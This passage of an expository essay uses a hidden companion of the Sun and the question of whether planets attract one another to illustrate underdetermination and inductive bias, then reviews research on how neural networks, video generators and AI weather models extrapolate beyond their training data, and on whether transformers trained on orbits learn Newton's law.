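where *h* is zero at every distance that a recorded planet visits and anything at all elsewhere. Every such law fits the orbits perfectly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* makes the general point that infinitely many curves pass through any finite set of points. Each new point rules out infinitely many of them and leaves infinitely many more. The encyclopedia also warns that scientists rarely test theories by fitting curves to points, so the analogy proves little by itself. Most choices of *h* are contrived, and an astronomer would set *h* to zero without a second thought. It is harder to dismiss the doubt about whether planets attract anything, since both answers are reasonable.

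### Whether planets attract one another

Two different laws can fit the same planetary orbits. Under the Sun-only law, a planet's acceleration comes entirely from the Sun's inverse-square pull. Under universal gravitation, all the other planets pull on it too. If the planets are light, their combined pull is tiny. Even Jupiter at its closest pulls on the Earth with only about 1/18,000 of the Sun's strength, so rough records of the orbits would fit either law. In the simulated orbits of Vafa and colleagues, who omitted the planets' mutual pull, even more precise records could not distinguish the two laws. Those orbits fit the Sun-only law and universal gravitation among planets of negligible mass equally well.

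If a heavy new body arrived, the planets would keep their orbits under the Sun-only law but change course under universal gravitation. Under a third law, in which every body except the Sun repels the others, they would be deflected in the opposite direction. All three laws fit the old orbits, so the old records cannot be used to tell them apart.

Newton also had to infer the law from the orbits. *From the Phenomena of Motions to the Forces of Nature* (Stein, 1991) traces his argument. Newton first converts the regularities of the orbits into accelerations that point towards the central body and fall off with the square of the distance. He then compares the Moon with a falling stone. The Moon is about 60 Earth radii away, and its acceleration is about 1/3,600 of the stone's, as the inverse-square rule requires if ordinary weight holds the Moon in its orbit. Christiaan Huygens and Gottfried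 Leibniz regarded this as a great discovery, even though both opposed Newton's more general theory. Jupiter and Saturn have moons, so they too must be centres of attraction. Venus and Mercury have none, but Newton included them because he held that they were "doubtless" bodies of the same sort.

To get from there to attraction between all bodies, Newton used his third law of motion, that every action has an equal and opposite reaction. If the Sun pulls on Jupiter, then Jupiter pulls on the Sun. Stein objects that this does not follow from the observations. They show that a force directed towards the Sun acts on Jupiter, but not which body exerts it, and the third law places the reaction on that body. Many people in Newton's day thought that bodies could act on each other only by contact. On their view, invisible matter next to Jupiter pushed it towards the Sun, and the reaction would act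 on that matter. Newton assumed instead that the Sun exerts the force, which Stein calls "a very far-reaching hypothesis".

Universal gravitation contradicts some of the regularities Newton started from, because planets that attract one another do not follow Kepler's laws exactly. Perfect Kepler orbits would be evidence that planets attract one another weakly or not at all. According to Stein, Newton eventually based his case on how well the theory accounted for the planets, the comets, the Moon and the tides, and much of that evidence came from outside the regular orbits of the planets.

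The encyclopedia distinguishes transient under-determination, which better evidence can resolve, from the permanent kind, which no possible evidence could. For the real solar system, the under-determination about whether planets attract each other was transient, because Jupiter's effect on Saturn is large enough to measure. For a predictor confined to simulated orbits without mutual pulls, it is permanent, because more orbits of the same kind would not settle the question. The philosophers Larry Laudan and Jarrett Leplin argued in 1991 that theories that fit the evidence equally well today may stop doing so once instruments improve, and that one of them may gain support from other well-tested theories. Their argument works well for astronomers, who can observe something new, such as a comet, but much less well for a network whose training data are already fixed.

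Some questions that observations can never settle don't affect forecasts. Newton's theory makes the same predictions whether the whole universe is at rest or moving at a constant velocity, so a forecaster never needs to know which. But whether planets attract other bodies affects the forecast as soon as a heavy new body arrives.

### A hidden companion near the Sun

Suppose an unseen body with 0.0001 of the Sun's mass (about 33 Earths, or twice Neptune) gradually settles into a tight orbit around the Sun. The Earth's orbit was circular beforehand, and the body's journey inward disturbs it too little to matter. From 1 AU away, the body pulls almost exactly as it would from the Sun's centre, so under universal gravitation the central mass grows from *M* to *M*(1 + ε), with ε = 0.0001.

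The extra pull points towards the Sun, so it leaves the Earth's angular momentum unchanged. Per kilogram, this is

$$rv=\sqrt{GMr}$$

on a circular orbit. If *M* rises by the fraction ε and the product *Mr* stays fixed, *r* must fall by the same fraction, or about 15,000 km. The length of the year is

$$T=2\pi\sqrt{\frac{r^3}{GM}}.$$

The smaller orbit shortens it by a fraction 3ε/2 and the larger mass by a further ε/2, so

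$$\frac{T'}{T}\approx 1-\tfrac32\varepsilon-\tfrac12\varepsilon=1-2\varepsilon.$$

The year shortens by 0.0002 × 365.25 days, or about 1.75 hours. (A sudden arrival would make the orbit very slightly elliptical but shorten the year by the same amount.)

Each year the Earth gets another 0.0002 × 360° = 0.072° ahead of where it would have been. After ten years it is 0.72° ahead, about one and a half times the Moon's apparent width. Seen from the Earth, the Sun is also 0.72° further along its yearly path against the stars. The Moon gains 12.19° a day on the Sun, so it takes another 0.72/12.19 of a day to catch up, and new moons and solar eclipses come about 85 minutes late. This estimate assumes that the Moon's orbit around the Earth is unchanged. The Sun would actually disturb that orbit slightly more than before and slow the Moon a little, which would add roughly ten minutes to the delay.

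None of this happens under the Sun-only law. The orbits recorded before the companion arrived are consistent with both an 85-minute delay and no delay.

No method could predict the delay from those records. A Babylonian astronomer using the Saros table might not notice it for more than a decade, because it would be smaller than the usual timing errors. After a full Saros, eclipses are more than two and a half hours late. Relative to the node, each new Moon in a series used to fall half a degree further west than the last, but now falls about a degree further east. This pushes young series back out of the zone where eclipses happen, while series near their end start to move back towards the node. The old counts of months no longer describe this drift, and finding new ones requires years of new eclipse observations.

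A forecaster with fitted ellipses can refit the Earth's orbit to new observations, but this corrects only the Earth's orbit. Kepler's third law links the planets through a shared constant, *k*, but this link isn't enough to correct the other planets' orbits. Combining the *k* from the Earth's new orbit with Mercury's old orbit size gives only a quarter of the true change in Mercury's period, because Mercury's orbit has also shrunk. Each planet needs its own new observations and fit.

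The calculation from forces is also wrong at first, but correcting it requires only one new number, the fractional increase ε in the central mass. The Earth's lead of 0.072° a year equals 720° × ε, so ε is 0.0001. The forecaster raises the central mass by that fraction and reruns the calculation from the planets' positions and velocities at the time of the arrival. This corrects the predictions for every planet, including those nobody has observed since. The table gives the results for circular orbits.

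| Planet | Old period (days) | Period shortens by | Lead after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 88 | 25 minutes | 2.99° |
| Earth | 365.25 | 1.75 hours | 0.72° |
| Jupiter | 4,333 | 21 hours | 0.06° |
| Saturn | 10,759 | 52 hours | 0.02° |

An observer can then check whether Mercury is three degrees ahead. Astronomers in a similar way looked for the unseen planets they had proposed to explain the motions of Uranus and Mercury. They found Neptune, proposed to explain Uranus's motion, but not "Vulcan", proposed to explain Mercury's.

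One number is enough only because the companion is so close to the Sun. If it were farther out, the forecaster would also need its position and velocity. The forecaster also cannot tell from the Earth's motion whether the Sun has a companion or has become heavier, although the difference hardly matters for this forecast. A more basic assumption in the calculation is that the companion attracts as the Sun does, which the earlier orbits did not establish.

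### Why a learner has to choose

When several laws fit the data, a learner's inductive bias determines which one it chooses. The review *Deep Learning in Astrophysics* (2025) recounts computer scientist Tom Mitchell's proof that a learner without such a bias can do no better than memorise. A neural network's bias comes largely from its architecture and training procedure. Vafa and colleagues tested how a transformer trained on simulated orbits extrapolated from a small amount of data, and found that it had no inductive bias towards Newton's mechanics.

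The no-free-lunch theorems state the limits on learning without a bias, and Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) prove one of them by counting in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*. Suppose the inputs and outputs are whole numbers from 0 to 18. A learner sees that 4 gives 4, 8 gives 8 and 11 gives 11, and must predict the output for 0. Sixteen inputs are unseen, each with 19 possible outputs, so 19¹⁶ functions (about 288 quintillion) fit the data. Exactly one nineteenth of these functions give each possible output for 0, so without a bias the learner has no reason to prefer any answer.

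Most people would guess that the output equals the input, which fits the observed points. The function *x* + (*x* − 4)(*x* − 8)(*x* − 11), with the result reduced to its remainder on division by 19, fits them just as well but gives 9 for the input 0. Its extra term is zero at exactly the observed points, like *h*(*r*) in the contrived law of gravity. Statistical theory supports choosing from a small class of candidates, because a good fit is then less likely to be luck, but it does not determine which small class contains the true function. In this example, the straight lines form a class of 361 functions, and the functions *x*³ − 4*x*² + *a*₁*x* + *a*₀, which include the cubic above, form another class of the same size.

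*The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms* (Wolpert, 1996) shows that, loosely speaking, any two learning methods outperform each other on equally many possible targets when each prediction on unseen cases is scored as right or wrong. This holds even if one method is cross-validation, which picks the candidate with the lowest error on held-out data, and the other is "anti-cross-validation", which picks the candidate with the highest.

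Ebtekar and colleagues argue that learning from past problems which bias to use is itself a learning problem, so the same counting argument applies to it. They illustrate this with a toy model of evolution in which each creature computes a fixed function and survives a day only if it answers that day's question correctly. If the initial population contains every function in equal numbers, the survivors of three days do no better than chance on the fourth.

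A better reply is that real problems aren't drawn evenly from all possible functions. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, measure the complexity of data by the length of the shortest program that produces them. Random data can almost never be compressed much, since at most one string of bits in 512 can be shortened by ten bits or more. Real data sets usually compress well, and neural networks seem to be biased towards simple patterns. Networks built for images could compress the labels of tabular data on unrelated subjects, and language models gave higher probability to simpler number sequences even before training. On this view, a single learner biased towards simplicity can do well on many kinds of problem, and the success of general-purpose networks supports this.

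This account is convincing for learning in familiar conditions. Goldblum and colleagues distinguish the problems a learner handles badly from out-of-distribution cases on which a trained model fails. With the hidden companion, a preference for short programs may even favour the wrong law. The Sun-only law has one term, while universal gravitation adds a sum over planets and a mass for each. If those masses are too small to affect the data, they make the program longer without improving the fit. One could object that "every body attracts" is the simpler law because it makes no exception for the Sun. Which law is shorter depends on the language of the program, and *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) argues that the choice of language is part of the inductive bias. The paper treats the simplicity bias attributed to neural networks as a substantive assumption about which models are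 good, rather than a neutral rule of method.

Ebtekar and colleagues accept that simplicity is relative, and propose favouring programs that are short given all the information the learner already has. They prove that another method can beat this ideal only to the extent that it contains extra information about the data. Universal gravitation is simpler, in this sense, for an astronomer who knows about tides, comets and falling stones than for a network that has only received the positions of low-mass planets.

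*The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (2022) rejects the sceptical conclusion that no learning algorithm has any justification. It argues that many standard algorithms take both data and a model chosen by the user, and that we can justify them relative to that model. The JPL tables are an example, since their makers assume the form of the law. Such a fit can be the best available under that law without supporting the law itself.

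### Equal scores, different predictors

The same problem appears in trained networks. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues called a training procedure underspecified if it can return many predictors that perform equally well on held-out data. They contrasted this with failures that the training data make unavoidable. In one such failure, a network for diagnosing skin lesions relied on the ink marks that doctors had drawn around suspicious spots. The marks did predict the diagnosis in the training data, so one would expect every network trained on those data to rely on them. Underspecification instead makes identically trained networks differ from one another.

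The simplest example from D'Amour and colleagues is an epidemic. Let β be the rate at which an infected person infects others early on, and *D* the average number of days a person stays infectious. At first nearly everyone is susceptible, and the number of infections grows at the rate β − 1/*D*. Early data determine only this difference, much as an orbit determines only *GM*. A growth rate of 0.1 a day fits both β = 0.6 with *D* = 2 and β = 0.15 with *D* = 20. In the standard model they use, about 1.5 per cent of the population is infected at the peak with the first pair of values and 30 per cent with the second. In their simulations, the fitted values depended on the initial guess for *D*, and two fits that matched the early data identically predicted peaks that differed by orders of magnitude. Epidemiologists address this by using outside information, such as how long patients shed virus.

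Researchers trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network, changing only the random seed, which sets the initial weights and the order of the training images. The copies scored 75.9 per cent on the usual test, give or take 0.11 percentage points, but there was still substantial uncertainty about how accurate they would be on altered images. In a genetics study, the same researchers built 1,000 predictors of eye pressure that were about equally accurate on British test data. Their accuracy varied far more on people from other backgrounds, and a predictor's rank on the British data only weakly predicted its rank on the others (a rank correlation of 0.135).

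Later work found the same effect in other systems. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) examined 25 reward models, networks that score a language model's answers so that training can favour the better ones. They were about equally accurate on familiar data but diverged on unfamiliar data. Pairs from different initial training runs disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 answers was best. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) reports that models of similar accuracy gave conflicting answers on up to about half of the cases. *Same Error, Different Function* (2026) attributes such differences in financial forecasting partly to another arbitrary choice besides the seed, that of the optimiser, which adjusts a network's weights. For medical imaging, *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) uses simulations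 to show that variation between seeds raises the amount of evidence needed to call one model better than another.

Larger networks seem to vary less from seed to seed. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small transformers from hundreds of seeds to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the networks fell into two clusters, those that could handle the longer sums and those that mostly could not. As the networks grew, more of the seeds landed in the successful cluster. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, found that the predictions of larger language models diverge across seeds early in training and then converge again, while those of smaller models never reconverge. *PolyPythias* (2025), a study of fifty language-model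 training runs, found that accuracy was generally consistent across seeds, apart from a few outliers.

Agreement between runs shows only that they share a bias, which may be the wrong one. Fifty networks trained on the orbits of light planets could all learn the Sun-only law. After the companion arrived, their forecasts would still agree with one another, but ten years later all fifty would predict the solar eclipses about 85 minutes too early.

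## What neural networks do outside their training data

The bias that determines which law a network learns also determines its forecasts for situations unlike any in its training data. These forecasts are often wrong, but in fairly regular ways. Some networks extrapolate in a straight line beyond the training data, others predict something close to an average answer, and some video generators reproduce the most similar training case. Researchers described these three behaviours between 2020 and 2024. Work from 2025 and 2026 has confirmed some of these findings and complicated others.

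### Straight lines beyond the data

Many networks consist of ReLU units. Such a unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds a constant offset, and outputs the result if it is positive and zero if it isn't. With a single input *x*, one layer of these units and a weighted sum give

$$f(x)=c+\sum_i a_i\,\max(0,\;w_i x+b_i).$$

Each unit contributes a line with one kink, at *x* = −*b<sub>i</sub>*/*w<sub>i</sub>*, and training arranges the kinks so that the sum follows the data. Beyond the outermost kink, the output is a straight line. In *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) showed that the straight part starts close enough to the training data to matter. They proved that, for extremely wide two-layer networks that learn in very small steps, the slope of the output along any direction away from the origin approaches a fixed value, and its difference from that value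 shrinks in proportion to one over the distance. They also trained ordinary networks of various depths and widths and fitted straight lines to the outputs outside the training range. The fits always had an *R*² above 0.99.

Now train such a network on the Sun's pull between 0.5 and 2 AU, in units that make the pull at 1 AU equal to 1, so that the right answer is 1/*r*². Suppose it fits perfectly inside that range and continues along the tangents at the two ends. The slope of 1/*r*² is −2/*r*³, which is −16 at 0.5 AU and −0.25 at 2 AU, so

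$$f(0.1)=4+16\times 0.4=10.4,\qquad f(4)=0.25-0.25\times 2=-0.25.$$

The true values are 100 and 0.0625. Close to the Sun, the network predicts about a tenth of the real pull. Farther out, its prediction falls to zero at 3 AU and then turns negative, which means the Sun repels instead of attracts. A planet at 4 AU would accelerate away from the Sun four times as strongly as it should accelerate towards it. A real network's line may have a somewhat different slope, because the theorem guarantees only that the line is straight, and its slope depends on the training data. The theorem applies close to the Sun only if the programmer first shifts the inputs so that zero falls in the middle of the data, which is common practice.

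Linear extrapolation works when the target function is linear. Xu and colleagues proved that, with enough data, their networks learn a linear function correctly everywhere if the training inputs surround the origin in all directions. In their experiments, holding one input constant or keeping some inputs negative made the errors much larger. Taking logarithms makes gravity linear, since log(1/*r*²) = −2 log *r*. The training range then runs from −0.69 to 0.69, on both sides of the origin, and a network that learns the line of slope −2 is right at 0.1 AU and at 4 AU. But the person choosing logarithms must already suspect a power law. If a second attracting body appears, the total pull is a sum of two power laws, and taking logarithms no longer makes it linear.

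Networks with S-shaped tanh units extrapolated a tanh function well if the training range was wide enough, but did badly on other functions. Networks whose units square their input extrapolated a quadratic function when they had two layers but failed when they had four. Large modern networks commonly use smoother units and rescale the numbers between layers, so the theorem does not apply to them directly.

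### Drift towards an average answer

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, studied networks whose inputs are images or text, with thousands of numbers each. As the inputs became less like the training data, the outputs became more alike and moved towards one value, which they call the optimal constant solution:

$$f^{*}=\arg\min_{f}\;\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}L(f,y_i).$$

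This is the answer that gives the lowest average loss *L* when the predictor receives no input. With squared error, it is the mean of the training answers. For a network that classifies handwritten digits, trained on equal numbers of each, it is a probability of 10 per cent for every digit.

The researchers measured how unfamiliar a test set was by training a small classifier to distinguish it from the training set. The more easily the classifier could do this, the closer the main network's outputs came to the constant. The trend held across eight datasets, three loss functions, and both convolutional networks and transformers, but not for adversarial inputs, which are deliberately altered to mislead a network.

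Each layer multiplies the incoming signal by its weights and adds its offsets. Signals from familiar inputs lie mostly in the directions that the weights transmit strongly. Signals from unfamiliar inputs overlap less with those directions, so they shrink from layer to layer until the offsets, which are the same for every input, dominate. When Kang, Setlur and colleagues calculated the output for a signal of zero at a late layer, it was close to the optimal constant.

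This is consistent with the straight-line result, because the theorem of Xu and colleagues describes inputs that grow without limit, while the images in the later study were rotated or noisy but no larger than usual. A planet at an unprecedented distance is closer to the case in the theorem, and an unfamiliar telescope picture is closer to the images in the later study.

The drift towards a constant output can be useful if that constant is a cautious answer. In one task, a correct label earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 4, and abstaining scored 0. Answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right exceeds 80 per cent, so the best choice without seeing the image is to abstain. The networks moved towards abstaining as the images became less familiar.

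### Copying the nearest training case

Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, trained video generators on simulated balls that rolled at constant speed, collided or fell. Each network received three frames, enough to work out the speeds, and generated the rest of the clip. A network with 310 million parameters, trained on 3 million videos of uniform motion, had an average speed error of 0.012 for speeds and sizes within the training range. Measuring speeds from the true videos gives an error of 0.010. Outside the training range, the network's error was 0.427. More data did not reliably reduce the error outside the range. A smaller network's error was 0.433 after training on 30,000 videos, 0.328 after 300,000 and 0.358 after 3 million.

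The wrong videos resembled training videos. After training only on slow balls (speeds of 1 to 1.25) and fast ones (3.75 to 4), the generator often made a ball of intermediate speed accelerate or brake towards the speed of one of the two groups, violating inertia. In another test, the researchers trained it on clips of balls moving at speeds between 2.5 and 4, plus mirror images of those clips. A slower ball then sometimes reversed direction after the first three frames. Kang, Yue and colleagues suggest that a mirrored clip was the closest match. But a slow ball moving right is closer in velocity to a fast ball moving right than to that fast ball's mirror image, so the match must depend on more than velocity.

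Experiments tested which features determine how a network matches a new case to its training examples. In all 1,400 test cases, a network trained on red balls and blue squares turned blue balls into squares and red squares into balls. Colour had the most influence, followed by size, velocity and shape. The experiments examined only the outputs, so they do not identify the process inside the network that produces them.

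The three behaviours give very different errors when applied to the Sun's pull. The constant in the table is the average of 1/*r*² over evenly spread distances from 0.5 to 2 AU, which is exactly 1. The nearest case uses the value at the closer end of the range.

| Distance | True pull | Straight line | Constant | Nearest case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 AU | 100 | 10.4 | 1 | 4 |
| 4 AU | 0.0625 | −0.25 | 1 | 0.25 |

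Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *PhysWeep*, tested whether a single default or the nearest case better describes the behaviour of three openly available video generators. They requested motion with a specific physical value, such as a strength of gravity, then tracked the object in the clip and calculated the value it actually followed. Neither account fitted two of the generators. The value depended on the random seed, which sets the noise from which a generator builds its clip. Different seeds gave different strengths of gravity whatever the request, even within the ordinary range. A second generator produced almost perfectly elastic bounces however bouncy the ball was supposed to be.

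Averaging over seeds would hide this pattern, because the mean looks like a single default that no individual clip follows. This is a good reason to distrust older claims about defaults that rest on averages. The result is limited because the test scenes were plain drawings, very different from the videos these generators had trained on, and because only a quarter of one generator's clips in the ordinary range showed motion regular enough to measure. The generators of Kang, Yue and colleagues learned from clips of the same simple systems, so the newer finding restricts the nearest-case account but does not refute it.

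### A new body under each behaviour

A network that copies the nearest training case treats a new body as a known one. If the new body has the brightness and distance of a light planet in the training data but a hundred times the mass, the network will predict the same mild disturbance that the light planet caused.

A network whose predictions drift toward a constant when a new body appears will miss that body's effect. In training systems with planets spread evenly around the star, the accelerations point in all directions and average to zero. A network that predicts accelerations and falls back on this mean will predict no force, so the planet's predicted path will be a straight line.

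A plain network can also ignore a new body. Suppose its input has ten places for planets' masses and the tenth was always zero in training. Each training step changes a first-layer weight in proportion to the input it multiplies, so training never corrects the weights on the tenth mass. If nothing else changes them, they keep their random starting values, and the new planet's effect on the forecast is arbitrary. But many training procedures also shrink every weight slightly at each step. If 100,000 steps each remove 0.01 per cent, the weights on the tenth mass end at about 1/22,000 of their starting size, and the network's output hardly changes when the planet appears.

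All this assumes that the input includes the new body or force. If it doesn't, the network at first makes the same predictions as before, however well it extrapolates.

### Extra cubes, sand and water

*ACWM-Phys* (Xue, Chen and colleagues, 2026) comes close to testing a new body directly. The researchers simulated eight tasks, most of them for a robot, and trained a separate video network on each, with 14,706 training runs in all. Each network received the first frame and the list of upcoming movements, and predicted the video. In the test runs, the researchers changed something specific, such as the number of cubes or the length of a rope. The errors below are squared differences between predicted and true pixels, in thousandths, with extra weight on pixels that change during the clip.

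| Task | Change in the test | Error, familiar runs | Error, changed runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push cubes | Number or position of cubes | 11.43 | 7.47 |
| Stack cubes | Direction of the target | 10.93 | 13.40 |
| Push a rope | Longer rope | 2.61 | 12.86 |
| Move a cloth | Size of the cloth | 63.68 | 93.67 |
| Push sand | More sand | 6.22 | 15.54 |
| Pour water | Amount of water | 11.81 | 14.21 |
| Seven-joint arm | Wider workspace | 13.45 | 53.80 |
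| Two-joint arm | Unseen goal regions | 5.63 | 8.89 |

The network mostly tracked scenes with four or more cubes correctly, although it had seen fewer in training. Occasionally a cube vanished abruptly. With extra sand, the predicted pile sometimes shrank, and with unfamiliar amounts of water, some of the water disappeared. Each frame of these videos still looks plausible on its own.

It's unclear how much the low error for cubes, 7.47, reflects performance on scenes with extra cubes. The main text of *ACWM-Phys* describes the test as one of unseen cube counts, but the appendix describes it as one of cubes near the edges of the table, with four or more cubes as a harder variant. Since the error fell, the changed scenes may also have been easier in some respects. Error averaged over pixels is a weak measure of how well a model handles extra cubes, because a cube that disappears affects only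 a small part of the picture.

Other tests find similar faults in video generators. *Principia* (2026) describes a clip of falling balls in which a third ball appears from nowhere, and another in which two blocks on springs travel about equally far despite their different masses. *Apple-π* (2026) found that video models handle motion under one law better than sequences in which the outcome of one law is the starting point for the next, as when a ball falls and then hits another. The models also did worse on real scenes than on simulated ones, although the same laws apply to both. The survey *World Models* (2026) concludes that video generators capture statistical regularities of physical behaviour, such as the tendency of objects to fall, without enforcing physical laws.

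### Weather forecasts without the strongest cyclones

Weather allows a cleaner experiment, because researchers can remove one kind of event from the training records and then test a network on real examples of it. *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025) describes such a test of FourCastNet, a network that predicts the state of the atmosphere six hours ahead and repeats the step for longer forecasts. The training data covered 1979 to 2015. Stronger cyclones have lower pressure at their centres, so the researchers made a copy of the data without any moment when the air pressure somewhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals. This excluded nearly all cyclones of Categories 3 to 5, along with a quarter of the data. For comparison, they removed the same amount of data from a second copy but kept the strong cyclones.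 A third copy lacked strong cyclones only in the western Pacific, and a fourth only in the North Atlantic. They trained 25 networks, five on each copy and five on the full data.

The test used 20 Category 5 cyclones from 2018 to 2023, with pressures below 970 hectopascals. The networks trained on all the data and those trained with a random quarter missing both forecast the strengthening of these storms fairly well, though they underestimated it somewhat. The networks trained without strong cyclones predicted pressures that barely fell below 980 hectopascals. When a forecast started from a storm stronger than any in their training data, they predicted that it would weaken. A forecaster relying on them would have expected a moderate Category 3 storm.

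The failing forecasts ended near the strongest storms left in the training data, well away from average weather, which looks more like the nearest-case behaviour than a drift to a constant. The usual scores did not reveal the failure. All the networks were about equally accurate on global weather and weaker cyclones, and those trained without strong cyclones predicted the storms' tracks about as well as the rest.

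Training on strong cyclones in some oceans helped the networks predict storms in others. Networks trained without strong western Pacific cyclones, but with strong cyclones from elsewhere, predicted strengthening for every Pacific storm in the test. For 3 of the 13, they did about as well as the networks trained on all the data. Networks trained without strong North Atlantic cyclones also did much better on Atlantic storms than those trained with no strong cyclones at all. Sun and colleagues found this surprising, because the inputs implicitly contain the location.

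The training data still included all the storms outside the tropics, which reach similarly low pressures, but these did not help the network predict tropical cyclones. Storms outside the tropics draw their energy from temperature contrasts between air masses, whereas tropical cyclones draw theirs from condensing water vapour, so pressure and wind are related differently in the two. A network can apparently reuse a relation it has learned in another place, but having seen similar values of one variable is not enough. Similarly, training on heavy planets around one star should help a network predict a system with a heavy planet around another star, provided that the heavy planets attract their neighbours in both systems.

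A follow-up by Sun and colleagues (2026) examined Dubai's 2024 rainfall, which was about twice the regional maximum in the training data. *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (Messori, Lau and colleagues, 2026) reports that two AI models forecast it up to eight days ahead. Sun and colleagues attribute this to similar events elsewhere in the training data. *Tianmu-TC* (2026) reports that a cyclone model trained only on the western Pacific also works in five other ocean basins.

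Researchers still disagree about how well AI models forecast record-breaking weather in general. The review by Messori and colleagues describes a study by Zhang and colleagues (2026) that compared forecasts of nearly 250,000 local heat, cold and wind records set over land in 2020, as well as those set in 2018. AI models were mostly more accurate than the leading physics-based model across all weather, but less accurate on record-breaking events at nearly all forecast lengths. Their errors were also larger when an event broke the old record by a wider margin.

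The AI models in that comparison issue a single forecast. Training on squared error rewards them for predicting the average of the possible outcomes, which is always milder than the worst one. Newer models produce a range of possible outcomes instead. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) found that such models beat the leading physics-based system on record-breaking heat in every region and at every lead time examined. *Beyond the record* (2026) reports the same for most of the variables and lead times it covers. Even single-forecast models do better when the scoring method first corrects each model's outputs statistically. Using this method, *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) found AI forecasts more informative than physics-based ones in most settings, including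 at record-breaking thresholds. However, the correction relies on cases with known outcomes, which don't exist for a truly new situation.

These results are strong evidence against the claim that AI models generally fail beyond local records. They don't refute the cyclone experiment, because a temperature that breaks the record in one place may be ordinary elsewhere in the training data. The newer evidence on cyclones is mixed. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) found in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* that the AI model FGN predicted positions better than the physics-based system for about 90 per cent of 41 cyclones from 2025, but still underestimated their peak winds.

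### Larger networks and more varied data

Optimists attribute many of these failures to narrow training data. If the data include enough different situations, a new one is likely to fall between known ones, where networks predict well. The experiments largely support this. When Kang, Yue and colleagues narrowed the gap in speed between the slow and fast balls, the generator handled most of the intermediate speeds correctly. In collisions, it did well on unseen pairs of speeds that lay among the training pairs and badly on pairs outside them.

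More varied training also helped the generator with new combinations of objects. Kang, Yue and colleagues built scenes from four of eight kinds of object, which gives 70 combinations, and tested the generator on ten it had never seen. People judged 67 per cent of its videos physically abnormal when it had trained on 6 combinations, 18 per cent when it had trained on 30, and 10 per cent when it had trained on 60. The training data also grew from 600,000 videos to 6 million, so the experiment doesn't fully separate the effect of variety from the effect of the amount of data. Network size mattered too, since a smaller network trained on all 60 combinations produced 24 per cent abnormal videos. The tests used only kinds of object that had appeared in training.

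In *ACWM-Phys*, quadrupling the network to about 800 million parameters cut the plain pixel error for the seven-joint arm by 32 per cent in the wider workspace and by 19 per cent in the familiar one. Most of the improvement came from the first tripling. The error in the wider workspace was still 3.8 times as large as in the familiar one, compared with 4.5 times for the small network. Kang, Yue and colleagues saw no improvement outside the training range for the uniformly moving balls when they enlarged their network to 456 million parameters.

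Messori and colleagues describe an experiment by Scher and Messori (2019), in which a network was trained on a simple mathematical model of convection. The network reproduced the system almost perfectly when the training data covered all of the system's long-run behaviour, but did very poorly in any part that the researchers had removed from training. More data from the remaining parts would presumably have changed little. For planets, simulations can supply data on the heavy bodies missing from the records, but whoever writes the simulation has to decide whether those bodies attract their neighbours.

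## Whether transformers trained on orbits learn Newton's law

Several groups have tested whether a network can learn Newton's law just by forecasting orbits, and they disagree. Vafa and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, on simulated planets and concluded that it had not learned the law. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, attributed the failure to the way the network received its data. Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, attributed it to the test, and found traces of the law in a network of the same design.

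All three groups were looking for a world model, an internal representation of the state of a system and the rules by which it changes. For a planet and its star, the state consists of positions, velocities and masses, and the rule is the law of gravity. Researchers can't find a world model by reading 109 million connection strengths, so they use probes, which test what a trained network represents. In some probes, they analyse the network's activations, the numbers it computes between input and output. In others, they retrain the network on a small task and examine how it generalises.

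### The inductive bias probe

Vafa and colleagues simulated 10 million planetary systems, each with one to ten planets and a star of between half and five solar masses. They recorded positions every week in half of the systems and every six months in the rest. They divided each coordinate, from −50 to 50 AU, into 7,000 bins and trained a transformer to predict the next bin, much as a language model predicts the next word. On held-out systems, its *R*² was above 0.9999. Compared with a forecast that leaves every planet where it was, its squared error was about 6,000 times smaller one step ahead and about 1,000 times smaller a hundred steps ahead.

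The inductive bias probe retrains this network on very little data and examines its predictions for the rest. If the network organises orbits by their Newtonian state, it should make similar predictions for orbits in similar states, even on a new task.

1. Invent a task by choosing a random weighted sum of the six numbers in the state. (The researchers drew 50 sums for each task and kept the one that best preserved the distances between states.)
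2. Calculate the answer for 100 points, each from a different orbit, and retrain a copy of the network on them.
3. Record the copy's answers on a common set of held-out orbits.
4. Repeat with new tasks until there are 100 retrained copies.
5. For each pair of held-out inputs, measure how close the answers are across all the copies.
6. Do the same with an "oracle", a simple predictor that receives the true state instead of the recorded positions.

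With *m<sub>k</sub>*(*x*) for the answer of copy *k* to input *x*, the closeness in step 5 is

$$I(x_i,x_j)=-\frac{1}{100}\sum_{k=1}^{100}\bigl(m_k(x_i)-m_k(x_j)\bigr)^2 .$$

The probe checks whether pairs that are close for the oracle are also close for the network. It doesn't score the copies for accuracy, because a hundred examples don't determine a task completely. Most pairs that were close for the oracle were not close for the network. The network gave different answers for orbits in nearly the same state, and similar answers for orbits in very different states.

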